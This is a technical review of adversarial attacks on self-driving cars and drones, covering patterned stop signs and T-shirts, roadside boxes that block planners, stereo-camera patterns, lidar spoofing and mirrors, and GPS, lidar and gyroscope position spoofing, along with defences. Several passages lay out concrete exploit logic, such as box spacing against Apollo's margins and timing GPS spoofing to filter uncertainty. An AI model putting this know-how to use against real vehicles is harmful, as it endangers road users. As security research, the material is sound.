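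The 71.2% success rate overstates the attack's effect because it is an average over all nine distance ranges, and YOLO v2 could not detect even an ordinary sign from more than 20 metres away. By the same calculation, the published detection rates imply that an unaltered sign goes undetected about 66% of the time. Between 10 and 20 metres, the detector found the altered sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

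Distance also matters because a car only has to find the sign in time to brake. A car travelling at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ needs a distance of

$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 6 metres per second squared, which is hard braking, this comes to about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. One of the patterns made YOLO v3 miss the sign in most frames beyond 20 metres, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found it 90.4% of the time. At 30 mph, that was early enough to stop.

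The tracker also makes the car harder to fool. In one setting that Wang and colleagues tried, it deletes an object only after the detector misses it 40 times in a row. If each frame is independent and the detector misses the sign 71% of the time, the chance of missing it in any given 40 consecutive frames is about one in a million. That chance rises to 1.5% at a miss rate of 90% and to 45% at 98%. An attack that hides the sign in most frames can therefore still have almost no effect on the tracker.

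That calculation assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame, and so does the simulation, which deletes each detection at random. A printed pattern tends to cause longer runs of misses, so the simulated tracker may have kept tracking the sign more easily than a real one would.

### An attack designed around the car

Wang and colleagues next redesigned the patterns, changing two things about how the attacker computes them. The first was the mix of sign sizes in the images used to optimise the pattern. Earlier methods had given every size equal weight. But the width of the sign in the image, $s$, is inversely proportional to its distance, so a car approaching at constant speed sees the sign at each size for a number of frames proportional to

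$$\frac{1}{s^2}$$

The camera records twice as many frames while the sign grows from 30 to 60 pixels as it does from 60 to 120. Weighting all sign sizes equally instead gives the second range twice the weight of the first.

The second change was to optimise the pattern only for the distances at which hiding the sign can affect the decision. Hiding it makes no difference when the car is beyond the detector's normal range, or when it is closer than its braking distance and can no longer stop in time.

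The table shows how often the car ran the sign. It omits the speeds at which the car failed to stop for an ordinary sign.

| Detector | Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 25 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v3 | 25 mph | 0% | 40% |
| YOLO v3 | 30 mph | 0% | 100% |
| YOLO v5 | 25 mph | 0% | 10% |
| YOLO v5 | 30 mph | 0% | 80% |
| YOLO v5 | 35 mph | 0% | 100% |

With both changes, the average rose from 0% to about 70%. The new mix of sizes alone gave an average of 20%, and the restricted range alone gave 28%. The 10% result also needed an extra adjustment to the pattern, without which the car always stopped. The attack worked better at higher speeds because a faster car has to detect the sign from further away, where it looks smaller and is easier to hide.

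Two further tests weaken the claim that the older attacks were harmless. In the first, the car braked at 3.4 metres per second squared instead of 6, so it needed about 36 metres to stop from 35 mph. The original pattern against YOLO v5 then made the car run the sign in 20% to 50% of trials, depending on the tracker's settings. The car's safety in the main experiment therefore depended partly on hard braking.

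The second test used a published T-shirt pattern that hides the person wearing it. Wang and colleagues added the pattern digitally to real video and used the resulting detection rates in the simulator. The original shirt caused collisions in 47% of runs on average, and the redesigned one in 82%. At 35 mph, the original caused a collision in at least 60% of runs with each of the three versions of YOLO.

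All these attacks were white-box, and the car used only a camera to find signs and pedestrians. A car with lidar, or with a map that marks the junction, would have another source of information. Some commercial cars also seem to keep a sign in memory after the detector stops detecting it.

### Patches that stop a car but cannot steer it

Wong and colleagues attacked three end-to-end driving programs from a public competition held in the CARLA simulator: NEAT and Rails, both from 2021, and TCP, from 2022. The attacker knew the internals of each program's neural network but not the rules or the controller that process its output. All three programs normally drove the test routes without a mistake.

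A patch on a straight road stopped all three cars. With TCP, the researchers repeated the test three times with the same result. For comparison, they also tried a patch of random noise and one optimised without allowing for how the simulator changes colours, and neither stopped the car.

The researchers then tried to steer TCP and NEAT out of their lanes. On the straight road, the patch was meant to send the car left into oncoming traffic, and on a right-hand bend, to make it go straight on. The patches changed the network's planned direction, but both cars stayed on course. Both programs have rules based on satellite positioning that can override the network.

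To find out which part of the software was responsible, Wong and colleagues switched off these rules. TCP then left its lane, but NEAT still followed the bend, probably because its controller absorbed the error. They also replaced the network's output with a constant turn, a larger and steadier error than the patches had produced. The cars still stayed in their lanes with the rules on, but with the rules off, NEAT's controller passed the constant turn on and the car left its lane, so the controller could absorb only a limited error.

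For TCP, the positioning rule alone makes steering attacks impossible at at least 30% of the locations in the simulated town. Even a better patch would fail there, because the program ignores the network whenever its direction is too far from the next target on the route. An attack might still work at the other locations.

The rule does not prevent an attacker from stopping the car, because it compares directions, and a stationary car has not gone in the wrong direction. If the car plans by waypoints, the attacker can stop it by pulling the waypoints towards it, so that the planned path has almost no length. A similar rule for speed would be harder to write, because a car often has good reasons to stop in the road.

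These programs are several years old, and the results may not apply to newer ones. The competition's more recent entries increasingly combine camera images with lidar, which Wong and colleagues did not attack.

### Small errors that cause a collision

The experiments so far started with an attack on a model and looked for its effect on the car. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, worked backwards from a collision. They looked for the smallest errors in the detector's output that would make a planner crash. If $\hat y$ is the scene as the planner receives it and $y$ the true scene, the search solves

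$$\max_{\hat y}\ m(\hat y,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad r(\hat y)<0$$

The score $m$ measures perception quality and equals 1 when perception is perfect. The value $r$ falls below zero when the car breaks a driving rule, here by colliding.

The search begins by deleting one vehicle at a time from all the planner's input. If a deletion causes a crash, the search shortens the deleted period from both ends until it is roughly the shortest that still causes one. It then restores the missing detections a few at a time, adds small errors in position and angle, and keeps each change that raises the score and still results in a crash. The search requires no knowledge of the planner's internals.

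Sadeghi and colleagues tested two planners in five CARLA scenarios. They first adjusted the system until, in each scenario, it survived 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors. The search still found a collision in all five. The table shows the results for a score that adds a penalty for long gaps in detection.

| Scenario | Missed detections | Average position error | Perception score |
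|---|---|---|---|
| Turning left across traffic | 1 of 384 | 12 cm | 0.97 |
| Overtaking a stationary vehicle | 2 of 341 | 21 cm | 0.97 |
| Turning right at a junction | 6 of 813 | 14 cm | 0.98 |
| Following a vehicle that overtakes another | 35 of 709 | 5 cm | 0.98 |
| Following a vehicle at constant speed | 63 of 473 | 55 cm | 0.88 |

Most of these error sequences scored better than 99% of the detector's ordinary output on real driving data. They were dangerous because the errors clustered in the moments when the colliding vehicle was close. The planner generally received accurate data about vehicles that weren't involved in the crash. In some cases the search shifted the reported position a little further in each frame, which pulled the tracker's estimate away from the real vehicle.

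A roadside attacker would struggle to reproduce this, because Sadeghi and colleagues fed the errors directly to the tracker, and a printed pattern or a laser gives much less precise control over a detector's output. The errors also had to be almost exact. When the researchers made small random changes to them, most of the collisions soon disappeared, although the perception score stayed high. They propose the method mainly as a way for developers to find weaknesses in a planner. They add that nobody can yet calculate the total probability of all such errors, so a developer can't assume these errors are too rare to matter.

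In *Sensor Data Validation and Driving Safety in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang (2022) attacked two camera-based detectors and reached a compatible conclusion, that a detector's loss of precision under attack did not correspond to the loss of driving safety.

### Misleading a car by driving near it

A planner also depends on predictions of what other road users will do next, and an attacker can influence those predictions by how they drive. *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2022) studied an attacker who drives beside an automated car and makes small movements within the lane, chosen so that the prediction model predicts a lane change. The attack can work even when the detector and tracker report the position of the attacker's car correctly.

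The attacker might maximise the predicted drift to the left, for example, averaged over the $L$ future positions in the prediction:

$$D=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}(p_t-s_t)\cdot n_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the predicted position, $s_t$ the position the attacker's car will actually reach, and $n_t$ an arrow of length one pointing left. To keep the attacker's path drivable, the attack may move it at most one metre from a normal path at any point, and the car's speed, acceleration and changes in acceleration must stay within the range of ordinary driving in the recorded data.

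Across three prediction models and three sets of recorded traffic, the attack raised the average prediction error by 167%. In 62% of cases, the prediction shifted by more than half a lane width, which the researchers treat as the point where the planner is likely to react. Even when the path could differ from normal by only 20 centimetres, 27% of attacks on one urban data set shifted the prediction that far. Attackers who could only query the model did about as well as those who knew its internals, because there are few ways to vary a path within these limits.

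A single wrong prediction may not matter if the next one is right. Misleading several predictions in a row is harder, because they use overlapping parts of the same path and a movement that misleads one may not mislead the next. On the urban data, 54% of attacks caused a deviation of more than half a lane width when they had to mislead the model for one prediction, but only 22% did when they had to mislead it for three seconds.

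In one three-second example, the attacker's car drove straight ahead next to the automated car, never more than half a metre from its normal path. Its predicted drift to the left grew from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and its predicted path crossed the automated car's. Under the planning rules of the Apollo driving software, the automated car would have had to brake at 12 metres per second squared to stay behind the crossing point. The tyres of an ordinary car can't brake that hard, so the car would in practice make a full emergency stop, with a risk that the car behind runs into it. Zhang, Hu and colleagues also reproduced the attack on Apollo 6.0 in a simulator.

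In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) used a model of how vehicles move to compute false trajectories that a real car could follow. Their attack raised prediction error by more than 50%, and in simulation it made an automated car leave the road or hit another vehicle.

Both attacks require precise driving. The attacker has to forecast the surrounding traffic, compute a path and follow it to within a few tens of centimetres, which probably means that software has to drive the car. Either attack could also fail if the victim's tracker smooths out a wobble of 20 centimetres before it reaches the prediction model.

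### Boxes beside the road

An attacker who only wants to stop a car may not need to fool any model. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for harmless objects that keep a cautious planner from proceeding. The planners they tested use hand-written rules rather than machine learning, and they react to a correct description of the scene.

Apollo supplied one example. Its planner kept a margin of 0.4 metres from any stationary object and treated a lane as blocked if the remaining space was narrower than the car, which it took to be 2.11 metres wide. Suppose that someone places a cardboard box just outside each edge of a lane 2.7 metres wide, which is the minimum for a city street. The planner then calculates

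$$2.7-2\times 0.4=1.9\ \text{metres}$$

and concludes that the car won't fit, although the lane is empty. On a road with a single lane, the car stops and stays there. The two boxes can be up to five metres apart along the road, which makes them look less deliberate.

By the same arithmetic, boxes outside a lane can't block it if it is wider than 2.91 metres, so many ordinary roads are safe from this version of the attack. Autoware, another open-source driving system, had a similar flaw with larger margins, so boxes would block wider lanes too.

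Wan and colleagues built a tool called PlanFuzz to find such flaws automatically. A tester writes a rule a sensible planner should obey, such as "keep driving if every stationary object is off the road". The tool then generates scenes that satisfy the rule's condition and changes them step by step, guided by how close the planner's code came to deciding to stop. In the example above, it would favour scenes in which the calculated gap was only slightly wider than the car.

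PlanFuzz found nine previously unknown flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could stop the car permanently, one could keep it from its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. In one simulated case, a car abandoned a necessary lane change because of a vehicle behind it that was not going to change lanes.

Finding these flaws requires the planner's source code, but an attacker may need only two boxes to exploit one. The flaws also mean that caution has a drawback as a defence. A wider margin around every object protects against errors in a pedestrian's estimated position, but it also gives an attacker more ways to block the road.

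### A 2026 attack on recorded video

Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, returned to end-to-end networks with an attack on steering and speed at once. Earlier attacks of this type had mostly targeted steering alone. UniAda adds one faint pattern, the same in every frame, to a whole video. It computes the pattern $\tau$ by solving

$$\min_{\tau}\ \sum_{n}\left[w_S\,L_S(x_n+\tau)+w_A\,L_A(x_n+\tau)\right]$$

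where $x_n$ is a frame of the video. The losses $L_S$ and $L_A$ fall as the network's steering and acceleration move further in the attacker's chosen directions. The method adjusts the weights $w_S$ and $w_A$ during the search, giving more weight to whichever aim is making slower progress. Otherwise, the pattern can end up changing the speed while barely affecting the steering.

On seven simulated videos, the pattern shifted the steering of two networks from 2019 by 29° and 26° on average, and their speed output by 22 and 20 kilometres per hour. It changed no pixel by more than 2 of the 255 brightness levels. On seven real videos, a third network was harder to fool. Its steering shifted by only 3.5° and its speed output by 11 kilometres per hour, even with changes of up to 5 levels. This network also takes in a measure of motion between frames, which the attack did not alter.

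None of these errors moved a car, because the researchers tested the networks on recorded video. Each new frame showed the road as the original driver had met it, however wrong the network's last command had been. In a closed loop, where the network's commands control the car, a car that had steered 29° to the right would soon have a different view, and the pattern might not work on it. The researchers also computed each pattern from the video they tested it on, so an attacker would have to know the images in advance. Applying a pattern that covers the whole image also requires access to the camera or the software. A pattern computed for one of the 2019 networks worked poorly on the other, even though the two are closely related.

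UniAda therefore provides evidence only about components, three years after Wang and colleagues criticised the field for not testing beyond them. Zhang, Keung and colleagues present it as a way to test networks during development, and a recording may be enough for that. It can't show whether a rule like TCP's, or one of the detectors built for attacks on end-to-end driving, would have prevented the error from affecting how the car moved.

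### Does the rest of the car protect it?

The original stop signs and the failed steering attacks suggest that a car's other components protect it from most errors in a single model. But those attacks may have failed because the attackers optimised for the wrong thing. The redesigned signs support this explanation, because they raised the violation rate from 0% to about 70% with the same detectors and simulated car.

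Each reading is right about a different kind of protection. A tracker gets all its information about the sign from the detector, so it only raises the miss rate that an attacker needs, and a better attack can reach that rate. The original patterns caused misses in 27% to 34% of frames between the braking distance and the limit of the detector's range, and the redesigned ones caused misses in 57% to 85%. But TCP's steering rule uses satellite positioning, which a patch cannot affect, so at some locations no patch can succeed. That protection holds only if the position is correct. Wong and colleagues assumed that the attacker could not falsify it, and an attacker who could might use the rule to make the car misbehave.

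In *Evaluating Automated Driving Planner Robustness against Adversarial Influence*, Molina-Markham, Ionescu and colleagues (2022) tested another check of this kind. Their simulated car compared the outputs of two detectors with its satellite position and a map of known stop signs, and alerted the driver if these disagreed suspiciously. An automated search for an altered sign that would defeat the check found none in 150 attempts.

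This evidence is weaker than it might appear. Each simulation took about an hour, which limited the search, and the attacker could vary only the strength of the pattern and the height and angles of the sign. The method that produced the patterns was designed to fool one of the two detectors, so nobody had tried a pattern optimised against both. Molina-Markham and colleagues warn against trusting a fixed set of tests. On some of their altered signs, the protected car scored no better than an unprotected one, and a tester who used only those signs would have concluded the check was useless.

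Component-level results still matter, because an attack on a model has to fool the model before it can affect the car. But an overall success rate is a poor guide to danger. One detector missed 71% of frames without causing harm, although another with a near-perfect score could have caused a crash. It would be more useful to report the miss rate at the distances where the car has to decide, along with the longest gap between detections.

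### What a simulator leaves out

Each group simplified something that could change its results. Wong and colleagues switched off the simulator's lighting effects on their patches because bright daylight bleached the colours and made the patches hard to optimise, but a real patch would be exposed to sunlight. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring detection rates outdoors, but they used a phone camera on sunny days, and their method lost the order in which the misses occurred. Sadeghi and colleagues fixed the movements of the other vehicles in advance, so no other driver could brake or swerve to avoid the collision. They report that this made little difference in their scenarios, which involve little interaction.

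The driving software in these tests is also a stand-in for the software in commercial cars. Apollo and Autoware are complete driving systems, but the tests used particular versions of them, and companies such as Waymo do not publish their planners. A simulated stop sign violation may therefore depend on a tracker setting or a braking limit that a commercial car doesn't share.

Few researchers have checked a simulated attack against a real vehicle. Molina-Markham and colleagues printed three altered signs that had scored low, average and high in simulation, then drove a car with a camera and satellite positioning towards them in a car park. The real scores differed from the simulated ones, but the signs ranked in the same order, which would happen by chance one time in six.

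## Physical trials with sensors and research vehicles

Few physical trials trace an attack's effects as far as the steering or brakes, and many stop at the output of a sensor or model. A Waseda University team notes in USENIX's *VehicleSec '25 Demo and Poster Session* (2025), a vehicle-security conference programme, that researchers run most end-to-end security tests in simulation because of cost and safety.

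### What a printed pattern has to survive

Distance removes detail. An object of width $w$ at distance $Z$ from a camera covers

$$s=\frac{fw}{Z}$$

pixels, where $f$ is the focal length measured in pixels. If $f$ is 1,000, an upright sheet of A4 paper is 21 pixels wide at 10 metres and 7 pixels wide at 30 metres. At the greater distance each pixel covers 3 centimetres of paper, and any finer detail blurs into an average. Viewing angle squeezes the pattern further, so that a sheet turned 60 degrees away from the camera looks half as wide.

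Sunlight, shade and headlights all change a printed pattern's colours, and daylight makes a projected pattern harder to see. The camera then adjusts exposure and colour, and the software usually shrinks the image before the model receives it. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) used small cars whose software squeezes the lower half of a 640-by-480-pixel image into a 224-by-224 square, discarding almost two thirds of the horizontal detail.

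Movement blurs camera images and shortens the time available for an attack. A car travelling at 60 km/h moves 17 centimetres in a hundredth of a second, which can smear roadside objects in the image. It takes three seconds to close from 70 to 20 metres away from a pedestrian, during which a camera running at 30 frames a second captures 90 frames. The adversarial pattern has to work in most of those frames while its apparent size and angle keep changing.

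*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a physical trial under mild conditions. A phone inside a car moving at about 7 km/h filmed a pedestrian wearing a patch printed on A4 paper. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the paper was blank and failed completely when it carried the patch. The researchers used the same car, phone, pedestrian and road throughout, but they warn that background, light and relative position still varied between recordings. At that speed, a car braking hard stops in about 30 centimetres, so it could still avoid a collision if the detector found the pedestrian at the last moment.

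### False distances from a pair of cameras

A stereo camera has two lenses side by side. Software finds the same point in both images and measures how far it shifts between them. This shift, the disparity $d$, gives the distance:

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d}$$

$B$ is the gap between the lenses. Close objects shift a lot and distant ones only a little.

The software finds matching points by comparing small areas of the two images, which works well when each area looks different from its neighbours. On a row of identical stripes, however, an area in the left image matches both the correct stripe in the right image and the stripes on either side. If the lenses are 12 centimetres apart, $f$ is 700 pixels and the stripes are 12 metres away, the correct disparity is 7 pixels. But if the pattern repeats every 3 pixels, disparities of 4 and 10 pixels fit about as well, and they would put the surface at 21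 metres or 8.4 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusion of Depth* that an attacker can precisely control the false distance a stereo camera system measures, using simple repeating patterns that can be designed without machine learning. They trace the weakness to how the camera samples an image into pixels and how the system calibrates its two views. When several matches between the views fit almost equally well, these small effects can determine which one the system chooses.

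They tested two standard matching algorithms, three deep-learning models, a model that combines stereo images with lidar, and two commercial stereo cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, the attack made obstacles appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres nearer. The formula may explain part of the difference. In the example above, an error of 3 pixels can make the surface appear 9 metres farther away but only 3.6 metres nearer.

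In the driving trial, researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). The perception system estimated that part of that vehicle was closer than it was. A half-second attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving framework. The researchers used a real vehicle and sensors at the university's closed testing facility, but demonstrated the attack at driving speeds, up to 40 km/h, only in the CARLA simulator.

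The braking result concerns obstacles that appear too close, where one short error can be enough to trigger the brakes. Making an obstacle appear too far away could be more dangerous, but the illusion would have to last until the car was too close to stop. This is about 10 metres from the obstacle at 40 km/h, with the hard braking assumed in the stop-sign experiments. A car covers 5.6 metres in half a second at that speed, so the attack would probably have to last much longer than the one that triggered the brakes.

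Attacks on stereo vision predate this study. *DoubleStar* (2021) used two bright lights, which the matching software mistook for a single object seen from two positions, so it reported a nearby obstacle that didn't exist. In *DepthVanish* (2025), Xing, Cao and colleagues found that simply repeating a texture worked poorly once it was made into a physical patch, so they optimised the intervals between the repetitions. The 2026 result suggests that such optimisation is often unnecessary.

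The error can also occur without an attacker, since fences and other regularly spaced objects produce similar patterns. Existing defences did not stop the attack. Bhupathiraju and colleagues propose using the similarity scores of the competing matches to recognise when the depth is ambiguous and suppress the false value. For deep-learning systems, they modified the model.

### Lane position and steering

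Lane centring keeps a car in the middle of its lane by detecting the lines on either side. Nguyen and colleagues report that in 2021 Sato and others showed that a patch on the road surface could make such a system steer the car out of its lane before the driver had time to react. Other attacks on lane detection have used shadows, tyre marks, and false lines projected by drones or shown on digital billboards. Shadow attacks work only at certain times and in certain weather.

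Newer driving software often uses its sensors to build a local map of lanes and road edges as it drives, rather than just detecting two lines. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the first physical attack on this kind of mapping. The attack uses subtle interference at the roadside, so the attacker doesn't have to put anything on the road surface.

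Lane detectors are also vulnerable to backdoor attacks. *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025) uses an arrangement of ordinary traffic cones as the trigger. The researchers collected 100 images of cones at four closed-road sites, by day and night, and the attack succeeded in 57 of them. Digitally adding rain, blur or occlusion to the images lowered the rate to between 45% and 49%. These rates are lower than in simulation, which the researchers expected because they had not retrained the model on real images of the sites. The test used still images and did not involve a moving car.

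Nguyen and colleagues measured steering in a small robot car on an indoor track. A neural network computed a target point from images of the road ahead, and a simple controller steered the car towards it at 1 to 2 metres per second. They tested each attack in 10 runs, each with 5 seconds of normal driving and 8 seconds under attack. In the only physical attack, a projector added false lane lines to the track. The other attacks altered data inside the car's software.

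| Attack | Average change in steering, in the car's own units | Drop in frame rate |
|---|---|---|
| False lane lines from a projector | 0.27 | 4% |
| Camera images altered using the network's gradients | 0.42 | 68.5% |
| Steering output overwritten | 0.72 | 0.3% |
| Frames delayed or dropped | under 0.1 | about 75% |

Most of the change in steering probably came from the false images, not from the computing needed to produce them. Altering the images took enough computing to slow the car's software, but delaying or dropping frames slowed it even more and barely affected the steering. The projector added no computing load, so a monitor that checked only for an overloaded processor would have missed it.

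The steering figures don't give the distance by which the car left its path. The low speed also matters, because above 3 metres per second the car's normal steering varied so much that the researchers had difficulty telling an attack from ordinary wobble. Their network used one camera and had no second source of position, unlike the driving programs whose satellite-positioning rules defeated Wong and colleagues' steering patches.

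Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, tried to lead a car to a different destination without causing an accident. The attacker drives in front of the victim in a car with a large display on the back. Software monitors the victim's response through a rear-facing camera and changes the displayed pattern if, for example, the victim doesn't turn sharply enough. The attacker prepares the patterns in advance using the victim's model or a similar one, and optimises each to work under the worst changes in background, weather and navigation data that a search can find.

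In the CARLA simulator, the attack took the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. Sun and colleagues also report hijacking a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car. This trial provides only limited support for the simulated result, because a model car on a test track encounters none of the traffic, weather or long routes included in the simulation.

One of the driving programs that Sun and colleagues attacked in simulation was TCP, which Wong and colleagues could stop but not steer. Feedback may explain the difference, because a roadside patch has only a few seconds to work, while a display on the car ahead stays in view and can be adjusted when an attempt fails. But leading a car off its route should trigger TCP's satellite-positioning rule, so the comparison depends on whether that rule was active in the version that Sun and colleagues attacked.

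A full-size vehicle doesn't guarantee a more realistic test. In *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran three trajectory-planning models on an Audi Q8 at three junctions. They altered the 97 numbers that described the car's motion, its lane and the surrounding traffic, by at most 0.05 each. The planned end point shifted by up to about 8 metres, compared with errors below 0.08 metres before the attack. The attack was digital and the planned trajectories never reached the car's controls, so the experiment measured the models' output but not its effect on the car's driving.

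### Hiding and inventing objects

Lidar spoofing uses false laser light to add points to a scan or remove real ones. Until recently, researchers had tried it only on sensors that were stationary or moving at no more than 5 km/h, from at most 15 metres away. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (2025), Sato, Suzuki and colleagues extended this to 60 km/h and 110 metres. Their roadside device tracks an approaching lidar and keeps a laser aimed at it.

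The researchers drove a car with a lidar on its roof along a private road towards a pedestrian standing two metres to the side of the lane. They made four runs at each of six speeds from 10 to 60 km/h. The table compares two recent sensors, one of which uses pulse fingerprinting, meaning it marks its own laser pulses so that it can reject others. The researchers adapted their attack on that sensor to exploit partial knowledge of its timing.

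| Distance to pedestrian | Ordinary sensor: detected without attack | Ordinary sensor: attack success at 60 km/h | Fingerprinting sensor: detected without attack | Fingerprinting sensor: attack success at 60 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60–70 m | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50–60 m | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 40–50 m | 89% | 100% | 70% | 100% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 100% | 53% | 87% |
| 20–30 m | 100% | 96% | 49% | 50% |
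| 10–20 m | 100% | 85% | 50% | 72% |

With the ordinary sensor, the attack hid the pedestrian almost continuously until the car was 20 metres away. Sato and colleagues take this as the braking distance from 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. That implies a deceleration of about 7 metres per second squared. If the software needs half a second to respond, the car travels another 8 metres before braking and cannot stop in time.

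The result for the fingerprinting sensor is weaker than the overall figures suggest. Between 20 and 30 metres, the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack, so the attack appears to have caused no additional misses at the distance that matters most. Sato and colleagues attribute the drop in success to moments when their device failed to pick up the lidar's signal. The two sensors also used different detectors, so the table can't be used to measure how much protection fingerprinting itself provides. Manufacturers introduced fingerprinting to stop lidars from interfering with one another. A more secure version would need more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

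Adding false objects is harder on recent sensors because many of them randomise the timing of their pulses. At 60 km/h, the researchers placed more than 1,000 false points in front of the car at a distance of 20 to 30 metres, but they did this on an older sensor with a predictable scan.

To measure what an automated vehicle would do, which the runs at higher speeds did not, Sato and colleagues used a research vehicle controlled by Autoware, with the older sensor. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car. Under attack, it drove into the mock car, at a top speed of 5 km/h. In a separate test at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack continued. The researchers kept the speeds low to avoid damage and because the test road was short.

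The slow crash was harder to cause in one respect, because a vehicle moving at 5 km/h can stop in less than 20 centimetres and the attack had to hide the mock car almost until contact. However, a slow vehicle is easier to aim at. This one also used a hand-written method that groups nearby lidar points instead of a learned detector, so the result shows that false measurements can cause a crash through conventional software as well. The test did not establish whether a commercial robotaxi with several lidars, cameras and radar would behave the same way. Sato and colleagues informed companies that use lidar before publishing, and acknowledge that these companies may have their own countermeasures.

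In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) attacked lidar with flat mirrors instead of a laser. Lidar calculates positions as if each pulse travels in a straight line to an object and back. If a mirror deflects the pulse, the sensor may register a point in empty space or receive nothing from a real obstacle. In a later version of the study (USENIX, *VehicleSec '26 Technical Sessions*, 2026), the false points triggered emergency braking in a vehicle running Autoware. Even small mirrors could make the software report a vehicle that wasn't there. Pulse fingerprinting would presumably accept the reflected light because it comes from the lidar itself.

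In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) altered a lidar's output with electromagnetic interference instead of light. In *Invisible but Detected*, Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues targeted the shadows that objects leave in a lidar scan, at distances of 1 to 14 metres, and proposed a check that succeeded in all their tests. These attacks enter the sensor by different physical routes, so a countermeasure against false laser pulses doesn't cover them all.

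### Fooling two sensors together

Many vehicles combine camera and lidar data so that data from one sensor can correct errors in the other. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that this stopped the lidar attacks known at the time, which added false points where the camera detected no object. They then designed an attack that adds false points consistent with the camera image.

A single camera gives the direction of an object much more reliably than its distance. A box around a car in the image corresponds to a region of space that widens with distance, shaped like a pyramid with its top cut off and called a frustum. False lidar points placed anywhere inside the frustum are consistent with the image, so they can make the car appear at the wrong distance while the camera still detects it in the same direction. In tests on widely used perception algorithms, combining the two sensors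 did not prevent this error.

Another attack from 2021 used an object instead of a laser. Its designers searched for a solid shape that both camera and lidar detectors would miss. Combining sensors for protection assumes that an attacker can't fool all of them at once, but a single shape can alter both the camera image and the reflected laser pulses. The attacker can leave the object on the road and walk away, but it has to work from every distance and angle at which the car might encounter it.

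The stereo study is newer, and its tests included a model that combines stereo images with lidar. The university reports the same basic weakness across everything the team tested. A second sensor helps most when it measures the same quantity independently and the software can identify which sensor is unreliable. If the software only blends the two, a large error in one can still shift the result.

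### False positions

Localisation software also has to decide how far to trust each source. A common method starts with a position $x_p$ predicted from the other sensors and corrects it with a satellite reading $x_g$:

$$\hat x=x_p+K(x_g-x_p),\qquad K=\frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p$ and $\sigma_g$ are the uncertainties of the prediction and the satellite reading. The weight $K$ is close to 0 when the prediction is reliable and close to 1 when it isn't.

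An attacker can exploit this by waiting until the prediction becomes uncertain. Suppose that a false satellite signal puts a car 2 metres to the left and that satellite readings have an uncertainty of 0.5 metres. While lidar and map data keep the prediction accurate to 0.1 metres, $K$ is 0.04 and the estimate moves by only 8 centimetres. If the lidar loses its match with the map and the uncertainty of the prediction grows to 1 metre, $K$ rises to 0.8 and the same false signal moves the estimate by 1.6 metres. The filter works as designed in both cases. A check that rejects sudden jumps may not help, because a jump of 2 metres is not unusual when the prediction is that uncertain.

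Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026), in *D-SLAMSpoof*, cite an earlier estimate that an error of 0.29 metres on an ordinary road, or 0.74 metres on a motorway, can be enough for a car to leave its lane. Their attack falsifies the lidar part of the position estimate. The targeted software estimates the vehicle's movement by finding the shift that best aligns each lidar scan with earlier ones. In a simplified example, if 900 real points align correctly and 100 false points imply an extra movement of 0.5 metres, the average error is 0.05 metres per scan. At ten scans a second, the position estimate would be off by 0.3 metres after 0.6 seconds.

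Real alignment software resists false points by ignoring those that don't fit, and in a city the many walls and corners provide plenty of correct points. Earlier attacks had therefore worked mainly in places with few features. Nagata and colleagues shape the false points to pull the estimate in a consistent direction and move them gradually enough that the software keeps accepting them. The attacker places one laser device beside a known route and needs no access to the vehicle's software.

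They simulated the device at 100 positions along each of three recorded routes and tested three localisation programs. In a physical demonstration in surroundings with many features, their attack disrupted the position estimate, while two earlier methods had no effect. No vehicle used the estimate to steer during the demonstration. They also built a defence that compares the lidar's estimate of speed and direction with readings from inertial sensors, which measure the vehicle's own motion. It detected the false positions with over 90% accuracy and switched to the inertial sensors until the attack ended. Inertial estimates drift, so a vehicle can't rely on them for long.

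Drones depend heavily on inertial sensors, and Jongsoo Han and Seulbae Kim describe an attack on these sensors in the 2026 USENIX programme. Two common autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, use a gyroscope many times a second to keep the drone level, but correct its position with much less frequent satellite readings. A false gyroscope reading changes the drone's movement at once, but the error doesn't appear in the position estimate until the next satellite updates arrive. Han and Kim used trial and error to train a policy that exploits this delay. It steered drones into a target area 10 metres in radius in over 85% of attempts, evaded an anomaly detector, and worked on real drones. Han and Kim assume the attacker can falsify gyroscope readings, and the attack requires watching the drone from outside throughout the flight.

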